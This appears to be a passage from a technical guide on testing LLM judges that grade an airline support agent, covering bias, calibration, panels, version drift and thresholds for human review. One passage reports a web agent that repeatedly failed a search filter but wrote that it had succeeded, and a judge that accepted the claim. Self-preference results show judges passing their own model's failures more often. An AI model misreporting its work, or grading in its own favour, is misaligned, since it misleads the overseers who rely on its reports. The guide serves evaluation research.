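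Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that twelve judges grading essays had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Adjusting each judge's scores using 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that this method can correct. In the worst case, it cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not fix disagreements about individual essays.

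The airline can adjust its tone scores in the same way, but subtracting the same number from every score may not be enough. In the bank study, the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 points depending on the model, so the judge understated GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Rewording the prompt can also shift the level. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of the prompts given to eight relevance judges. One judge's scores changed a lot, mainly in strictness, but the rankings changed much less. The airline should recheck the judge's level on its labelled traces after any change to the prompt.

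### Tone in other languages

An airline that serves customers in several languages can't assume that a judge tested in English applies the same standard in all of them. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had five judges grade the same content in up to 25 languages. A 2026 review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, reports that the average agreement across languages was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of ratings. The review also describes a study in which people and judges agreed fairly well on pairwise comparisons but less well on direct scores, especially in Bengali and Odia.

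Those studies cover general quality, while *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) covers social impressions. It compared Japanese raters with six language-model judges on matching emails by native speakers and learners. The raters gave the learners' emails lower scores for fluency, status and solidarity (roughly, how close they felt to the writer). The judges reproduced this bias, but all of them understated the gap in solidarity. They also treated learners differently depending on the learners' first language, which the Japanese raters did not.

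Judges may also use less of the scale in a language they know poorly. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that native speakers' average scores for different models in Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged from 1.89 to 2.89. Real differences between two agents would then look smaller in Bashkir than in English.

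Ng and colleagues acknowledge that norms about apologies and explanations also vary between cultures, and that the complaints in their study are in English and mostly concern American brands. The airline should have native speakers write and label the tone criteria for each language, and it shouldn't compare a Spanish tone score with an English one until it has checked the judge in both languages.

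### When tone affects other scores

The risk, mentioned earlier, that a polite agent gets a higher compliance score than it deserves is an example of a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences several scores. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges tended to give similar scores on different criteria even when a text was clearly weaker on some of them, and that scoring each criterion independently reduced the problem. In Sunkavalli's essay study, using a separate call for each criterion halved the halo effect. It is unclear whether the effect is stronger in model judges than in trained people.

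Controlled tests of tone itself are less alarming. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, rewrote answers to 4,500 questions while keeping their facts and logic the same. For one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, changing the tone moved the average score by only +0.17 or −0.07 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Adding a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points. But the favourable change in tone was to add neutral, scholarly terms, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of apologies or warmth.

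*Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a study of how models judge personality, also suggests that fluent writing doesn't fully hide mistakes. Its judge scored the models' explanations 2.1 to 3.4 points lower when the underlying answer was wrong, even where the prose looked plausible. But the study didn't hold the wording constant, so the wrong explanations may have been worse in other ways too. Advani, by contrast, found that confident words such as "successfully" made judges more likely to rate an agent's task as completed.

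None of these experiments compares a polite wrong reply with a curt correct one, but the airline can test the effect of tone itself. It takes traces in which the agent wrongly cancelled a booking and rewords the agent's messages to make a warm and a curt version of each. A person checks that the facts, promises and tool calls are the same in both versions, and the policy judge then grades them. If tone has no effect, then among traces where the judge passes only one version, it should pass the warm one about as often as the curt one. With ten such traces, a split of nine to one or more uneven, in either direction, would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

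The airline can test the opposite effect by keeping the wording and changing the purchase date throughout the trace, so that a correct refusal becomes a mistake. The compliance verdict should change, but the tone score should not.

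## How stable and how biased a judge's verdicts are

Testers can test a judge without human verdicts by changing something that shouldn't affect the grade and counting how many verdicts change. For example, they can reword an agent's messages and see whether the compliance verdict changes. They can also vary the order of two answers, their length, the model that wrote them or the rating scale. In the simplest test, they send the judge the same trace twice.

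### Repeating the same verdict

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can pass a trace on one run and fail it on the next. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five recent judges twice compare pairs of answers to 439 user questions. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7%.

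If a trace has one right verdict and two runs of the judge disagree, one of them is wrong. A judge that changes 10% of its verdicts between runs is therefore wrong at least 5% of the time on average. But a high repeat rate doesn't limit how often a judge can be wrong. A program that passes every trace never changes a verdict, and the judge in Im's study repeated 98.2% of its verdicts while passing most of the agent runs that the benchmark failed.

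In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) also found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992 out of 1. Yet when each answer appeared once in first place and once in second, it favored the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge with no position bias. Because the judge makes this error on every run, taking the majority of three runs would not remove it.

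To test whether the judge gives the same verdict when it grades a case again, the airline should use the settings it uses in practice but turn caching off. A cache returns the stored verdict, which makes any judge look perfectly consistent.

### Swapping the order of two answers

The airline may use a judge to choose the warmer of two replies. If the replies swap places, the judge should still choose the same one. (A judge that grades one trace at a time doesn't need this test.)

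Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard for judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but the audit covered only one dataset and two model families, and included no leading model from late 2026.

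Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges in October 2026. They also separated the effect of order from chance:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a repeat

If swapping the order changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repeating the same comparison changes 9%, order accounts for about three percentage points. This excess was at most 6 points for the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 21 and 37 points for two older OpenAI judges. Decision models were more sensitive to order than the 2026 language models. All eight decision models in the study were biased, by up to 24 points.

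Other recent results are less reassuring. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges picked the better of two summaries. Swapping the order changed 24% of verdicts for the most stable judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and 53% for the least stable, DeepSeek-V3.1. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only slightly biased in the chat comparisons by Norman and colleagues, so a result from one task may not apply to another.

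Judges may be more sensitive to order when the two answers are about equally good. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Two versions of the airline's agent will often write similar replies, so the airline should run the swap test on its own pairs.

A judge that chose at random would reverse half of its verdicts when the two answers are swapped, so a reversal rate well above 50% means that the judge is following the answers' position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal rate of 55.4% across four older open-weight model families, and 78.8% for Gemma 2 alone.

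The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, as Cooray and colleagues did. This removes the advantage of position, but it records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, even if the judge had a real preference. The surrounding software can also create an order effect. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program counted any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened.

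### Padding an answer and changing the scale

Testers check for length bias by adding harmless text that contains no new information. In the audit of eight judges, the effect of this padding was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Newer judges may be biased against longer answers rather than towards them. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. All five judges from 2026 penalised padding, so they sometimes rejected the better answer because it was longer. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because penalising padding would make a judge look more accurate.

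Studies that compare naturally long and short answers can't isolate the effect of length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. That may be because the longer answers contained more useful information.

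The airline can take traces in which the agent wrongly cancelled a booking, add a paragraph that repeats the flight details, and check that the verdict stays the same. It should also pad some compliant traces, in case the judge penalises length.

Emotional wording or an invented citation in the better answer also changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. The size of both effects is uncertain, because the emotional versions may have been less clear and a judge has good reason to distrust an invented source.

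*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must react when a small edit changes the right verdict, as well as ignore irrelevant changes. The airline should therefore pair each harmless edit with one that does change the right verdict, such as the change of purchase date described earlier.

To test the effect of the scale, testers have the judge rate the same traces from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 10. They convert both sets of ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and check whether the average or the order has changed. The audit found that stronger judges were less sensitive to the number of points on the scale, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results show that newer judges' ratings still change with the numbers used. Pass marks also don't convert exactly. A 4 out of 5 converts to 0.75, which falls between 7 out of 10 (0.67) and 8 out of 10 (0.78). If the airline changes the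 scale, it has to choose and test a new pass mark.

### Grading the output of its own model family

If the airline's agent and judge use the same model, the judge may favour the agent's work. Counting how often a judge prefers its own model's answers doesn't prove this, because those answers may be better. A fairer test compares how different judges grade the same answer.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

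rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the judge's bias is two places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | How often it ranked its own answer above another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
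| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below the others, yet it ranked them higher than the other judges did.

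Judges favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that each judge favoured its own answers but not which rankings were right.

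Self-preference also affects pass/fail grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examined how judges graded outputs that had failed a requirement a program can check. On coding tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often. GPT-5's ratio makes the problem look larger than it is, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of its coding verdicts overall. On simple writing instructions, neither model showed a clear self-preference.

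A model that wrote faulty code because it misunderstood the task may miss the fault when judging it for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this from favouritism by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer and one from an equally capable model. The distinction matters less to the airline, since a judge that misreads the cancellation rule as the agent does will pass the agent's mistakes.

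The bias can extend to other models in the same family. Awuni and colleagues compared four families without letting any judge grade its own output. When they held the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5 each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. An initial comparison had shown a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but it didn't account for Qwen's answers being the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Familiar wording may explain part of the bias. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's answers as to those in other answers, and accounting for this difference reduced the bias by 61%.

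The airline can run a similar test with agents built on models from two companies, A and B, by having a judge from each company grade the same traces. If each judge passes its own company's agent more often than the other, self-preference is a likely explanation. If both judges pass agent A more often but the gap in pass rates is larger for judge A, judge A may be better at detecting a real difference.

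### Why five judges may be little better than one

A panel of judges seems like a natural way to reduce errors. Suppose five judges each give the right verdict on 80% of traces, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

If the judges erred independently, the panel would be wrong on about 6% of traces instead of 20%. But judges tend to fail on the same traces, such as those where the purchase date is hard to find.

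Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model. Each trace has its own probability q that a judge will grade it correctly. These probabilities average p, and the model draws them from a beta distribution with two parameters:

s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p × s, β = (1 − p) × s

Here ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. When it is low, q is close to p on every trace. When it is high, q is close to 1 on most traces and close to 0 on the rest, so the judges are usually all right or all wrong. The chance that exactly k of K judges are right is

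P(k) = C(K, k) × B(α + k, β + K − k) / B(α, β)

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges and B is the beta function. Adding P(3), P(4) and P(5) gives the accuracy of a panel of five:

| Error correlation ρ | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94.2% |
| 0.39 | 80% | 83.5% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.70, all five judges are wrong on 10.8% of traces, compared with 0.03% if their errors are independent.

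The two highest correlations in the table are realistic for repeated runs of one judge. In the audit, correlations on LLMBar ranged from 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models and from 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3. The beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of these panels with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, while assuming independence gave an error of 7.8 points.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

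effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even a very large panel would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average judge. A company that doesn't know which judge is best can therefore use a panel to avoid relying on a weak one, but a company with enough labelled traces can look for the best judge instead. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

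These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the items were ambiguous even to people, so the correlation on airline traces may differ. Without labels, the airline can measure how often its judges agree, but it needs human verdicts to learn how often they make the same error. A panel from five model families also reduced self-preference in the study by Pombal and colleagues, but didn't eliminate it.

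### When the judge changes

Suppose the airline's old judge passed 84% of September's traces, and a new judge passes 79% of October's. The agent may have got worse, or the new judge may be stricter. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so the airline runs both judges on the same 400 stored traces from September:

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
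| Old judge passes | 306 | 30 | 336 |
| Old judge fails | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The new judge passes only 78% of the September traces, so October's 79% is not evidence of a decline. People need to read only the 36 traces on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is more accurate. The airline should also run the old judge twice, because some verdicts would have changed even without a new judge.

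A new version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient, and it isn't always a better judge. On the audit's pairwise datasets, accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Switching to another model family can also change the scores. In *ATOD* (2026), a test of agents in long conversations, using Qwen3-32B as the judge shifted scores by about 1 to 3.4 points.

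Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each one. It didn't have this problem when it reviewed code.

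Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently, the company should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of its scores has changed, the company can adjust them, though the adjustment may be incomplete. For GPT-5.5, it reduced disagreement about which proposals cleared the cut-off from 33% to 19%. A small test set of 48 proposals had also underestimated the change, putting it at 0.45 standard deviations.

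Providers can also update a model without notice. Choosing a dated version reduces this risk, but Zhang and Yang caution that it doesn't guarantee unchanged weights. The airline should therefore keep the full traces, the judge's prompt and the old verdicts, and regularly regrade some of the traces.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes an alarm that detects changes in the judge. The current judge keeps regrading a fixed set of outputs that people have labelled. A change in the agent can't affect those outputs, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the alarm correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs.

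Checking for a change too often with an ordinary significance test causes false alarms. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent tests have about a 75% chance of producing at least one. Li also found a 75% false-alarm rate when repeating such a test after every new grade on data where nothing had changed. Li's method instead starts with a stake of 1 and uses each new grade to bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the airline checks.

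## Measuring agreement with people and deciding when to ask one

Repeating or rewording a case shows how consistent a judge is, but only people's verdicts can show whether it is right. To validate its judge, the airline needs human-labelled traces that weren't used to write or tune the judge's prompt. These traces should come from several versions of the agent, because a judge may catch one version's faults more easily than another's.

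If staff look for violations only among traces that the judge failed, they will find only violations that the judge caught, and its specificity will look like 100%. They also have to read a random sample of the traces that it passed.

The airline can then compare how often the judge agrees with an annotator to how often two annotators agree with each other. If two annotators agree on 89% of traces, a judge that agrees with one of them on 87% is nearly as good as a second annotator, but 87% would be poor if the annotators agreed on 98%.

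The airline should also break the results down by type of case. If cancellations make up 4% of traces, a judge that is right on only 70% of them but 95% of the other traces is still right on 94% overall.

### Why the share of violations changes most measures

Suppose a judge passes 95% of compliant traces and fails 80% of violations. Its scores depend on how many violations the collection contains:

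| Share of violations | Raw agreement | Agreement if every trace passed | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 95% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.75 |

As in the 200-trace example, raw agreement rises and kappa falls as violations become rarer, even though the judge's error rates don't change. When 5% of traces are violations, the judge already has lower raw agreement than a program that passes everything. Kappa falls because two raters who both pass nearly every trace would often agree by chance. J stays the same because sensitivity depends only on the compliant traces and specificity only on the violations. Kappa is still useful for comparing two annotators, since neither is the standard for the other.

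Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges in the same order. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 outputs, 83 of them violations. Judge A flagged 63 of the violations and passed 784 of the 917 compliant outputs, for a J of 0.61. Judge B flagged only 47 violations but passed 848 compliant outputs, for a J of 0.49. Judge B nevertheless has the higher raw agreement, at 89.5% compared with 84.7% for Judge A.

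J measures how much of a real change shows up in a judge's pass rate, but it ignores random variation between samples. Judge B's pass rate varies less from sample to sample because B fails fewer outputs overall. At this share of violations, the airline would need only about 2% fewer graded traces with A than with B to detect the same change. A is clearly better at finding violations, but B sends fewer compliant traces to reviewers.

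In 100,000 simulated comparisons by Collot and colleagues, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% when choosing by raw agreement. The simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the advantage could differ for real judges. The argument for J also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every agent it compares.

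### How many violations to label

To estimate specificity to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, the airline needs about this many labelled violations:

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / 0.1²

Here s is the expected specificity. The formula gives 62 violations if s is 80%, 93 if it is 60%, and 97 if it is 50%, the worst case. The 40 violations in the earlier 200-trace example give a margin of about 15 points. The formula is less reliable when s is close to 100%. An exact calculation shows that a judge that catches all 35 violations in a sample could still miss one in ten overall.

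Most of the time goes into finding violations. If 5% of traces are violations, a random sample needs about 1,940 traces to include 97 violations, and reading that sample at three minutes per trace takes 97 hours. The airline also needs 97 violations for each clause or case type for which it wants to measure specificity separately.

### Twelve judges of web agents

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on traces of agents that use websites. They collected 1,302 traces from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. Six experts labelled whether the agent had achieved the goal, taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or repeated itself without making progress. A second expert agreed with the first about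 success 89.3% of the time on GPT-4o's traces from the WebArena benchmark.

The researchers set aside 196 traces for development and tested 12 judges on the other 1,106. They measured each judge's precision, the share of the traces it passed that experts also considered successful. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were false. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they failed 44% of the successful traces. One rule rejected the correct answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent gave it in a full sentence.

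Precision also depends on how often agents succeed. The sensitivity and specificity below are calculated from the GPT-4o judge's reported precision and the success rates on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Successful traces, according to experts | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 70.2% | 89% | 76% | 0.66 |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 63.0% | 86% | 80% | 0.66 |
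| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 63.0% | 56% | 94% | 0.50 |

The judge had the same precision on the last two benchmarks, but it was too lenient on VisualWebArena, while on the office tasks of WorkArena++ it marked nearly half of the successful traces as failures. A company that knew only the precision would not see this difference.

On WebArena, the judge agreed with the experts on 81% of traces, eight points below the agreement between two experts on the smaller subset. Its errors also favoured the Qwen2.5-VL agent over the GPT-4o agent. The experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of WebArena tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%, but the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order. Testers can't detect this problem from J if they calculate it from all agents' traces together, so the airline should compare the judge's error rates for each agent version.

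The judges did much worse at detecting side effects. With the text version of the page, GPT-4o mini found 71% of the traces with side effects, but only 7% of the traces it flagged had any. Lù and colleagues also found that judges accepted false statements in the agents' reasoning. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this. These models date from early 2025 or before, so a late-2026 judge may well do better.

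### People and judges on voice calls

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared people with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 120 retail and 122 telecom conversations. The voice agents had three set-ups: no information about the user, a fixed description of the user, or information inferred during the conversation. Three annotators and both judges used the same definitions. These are some of the average scores, with one annotator's scores as the human baseline:

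| Metric | Domain | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | Telecom | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | Retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Safety recall: confirmations requested when required | Telecom | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Retail | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Goal achieved after a speech-recognition error | Telecom | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| | Retail | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
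| Turns needed to recover from an error | Telecom | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| | Retail | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| Turn efficiency: ideal number of turns / actual number | Telecom | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | Retail | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

People and the judges differed most on the two safety metrics, especially in telecom. Singh and colleagues describe people as stricter on safety, but by their own definitions a higher score means a safer agent, so the judges, who gave lower scores, were stricter. They point to cases such as a locked SIM card, where transferring the customer to a human is the safe choice. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. An airline's rubric should therefore define when a transfer counts as correct.

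The judges gave higher scores than the person did for goals achieved after a speech-recognition error. They also counted fewer turns for recovery, with telecom averages below one, although recovery takes at least one turn. People had trouble with this metric too, and the three annotators' averages for the telecom agent with a fixed user description were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns.

Other parts of the human baseline are doubtful. Some of the annotators' scores for confirmations exceed 1, which is impossible for a share. One annotator's retail scores are identical for all three versions of the agent, so they provide no independent check on the differences between versions.

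The comparison also uses averages instead of verdicts on individual conversations. If human graders fail ten conversations out of 100 and the judge fails ten different ones, their averages match. For retail, the paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the human and GPT-4.1 scores across ten metrics. That correlation shows only that both gave high averages on similar metrics, and it drops to about 0.70 without recovery turns, the one metric that isn't on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

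### Two meanings of calibration

People who work with judges use "calibration" in two ways. It can mean adjusting the judge to match human labels, for example by rewriting its prompt or shifting its scores. It can also mean how well the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. A judge that is well calibrated in this second sense is right on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

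ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Take 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 6 points. A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful for finding mistakes. A judge that is right 81% of the time and always reports 81% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts, so it can't help a reviewer choose which ones to check.

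A judge's confidence can come from the probability it assigns to its verdict, from a number it writes down, or from agreement between several runs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) prompted the judge five times, each time with examples labelled by a different annotator, and averaged the probabilities. On one set of chat answers, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 21.7 points to 9.5. That model is old, so the airline should measure the calibration error of its own judge.

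### Correcting confidence for groups of cases

A judge can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for particular groups of cases. Suppose it reports 80% confidence whenever it compares two replies, and it picks the longer and the shorter reply equally often. If it is right 70% of the time when it picks the longer reply and 90% when it picks the shorter one, its overall calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident when it picks the longer reply.

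*Multicalibration* means correcting confidence so that it matches the human labels within many groups at once, and at each level of confidence. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to pairwise comparisons, with a method called CallM:

1. The judge states how confident it is that people would prefer the first answer.
2. A model turns both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and a program computes the difference between the lists and compresses it.
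3. A learning program uses pairs labelled by people to find patterns in these numbers where the judge's confidence is systematically too high or too low.
4. The program corrects the confidence for new pairs. If the corrected value crosses 50%, the verdict changes.

The researchers tested CallM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They measured the largest calibration error among groups defined by the answers' position, length or the model family that wrote them. CallM reduced this error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family, and raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Telling the program which groups to check reduced the errors further, by an average of 32% for length.

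Some of the gain in accuracy may come from learning what people prefer, because the program receives the content of the answers as well as the judge's confidence. CallM also copies flaws in the labels. If annotators favour long replies because they look thorough, the corrected judge will favour them too. The method works less well for rare groups, and the researchers have not tested it on judges that grade one trace at a time. An airline with 200 labelled traces has too few to search for hidden patterns, but it can compare the judge's confidence with its accuracy for a few large groups, such as refusals and refunds.

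### Choosing a threshold for human review

The airline can use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which traces to send to a person. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold so that

P(error rate among accepted verdicts ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted risk of choosing a bad threshold. Suppose the airline wants an error rate of at most 5%, with 90% certainty. It takes 300 labelled traces, starts with a strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts the errors and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit for the true error rate based on the exact binomial distribution.

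| Minimum confidence | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 210 | 7 | 3.3% | 5.5% |

The airline stops at a threshold of 95%, accepts about half of the verdicts and sends the rest to people. A threshold of 90% also looks good on these traces, but 210 verdicts are too few to show that the true rate is below 5%.

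Jung and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on summaries, with 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits, thresholds chosen from GPT-4-turbo's observed error rate met the target 47.5% of the time. A chain of three judges with thresholds based on the upper limit met it 90.8% of the time and accepted 55.7% of the verdicts.

Strict error targets can leave almost everything for people to review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small Qwen3 and Llama models judge factual answers. With a 5% error target, the judges accepted between 0% and 21% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the questions. Letting an unsure judge search the web and try again raised the share that Qwen3-8B accepted from 7% to 82% on one set of questions with a 20% target. The airline's judge could fetch missing booking data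 before asking a person.

A company can also send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used the decision model JEV first and sent comparisons to GPT-6 Astra when JEV was unsure. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its cost. On two harder sets of tasks, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs.

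Li and colleagues also found that about 100 local labels were enough to choose a threshold cautiously. Using a confidence bound instead of the observed accuracy cut the risk of losing more than two points against GPT-6 from about 45% to about 5%. But nobody reviews a mistake that both models make confidently.

### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the labelled traces have the same mix of cases as future traces. A calibration set with extra violations breaks this assumption, so the airline needs to choose its threshold using a random sample or reweight the set to restore the original mix. Changing the agent, judge, prompt or policy can also make the threshold invalid.

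*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence thresholds chosen for small Qwen3 models on familiar tasks still worked when the subject, the frequency of the right answers or the list of options changed. With Qwen3-0.6B's highest probability as the measure of confidence, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 15 of 27 tests. Adding other signals, such as the gap between the two most likely options, reduced this to 5 of 27. When the correct option was removed from the list, the paper's full method still accepted about 60% of the answers. A judge that can't return UNCLEAR could make similar mistakes when the evidence is incomplete.

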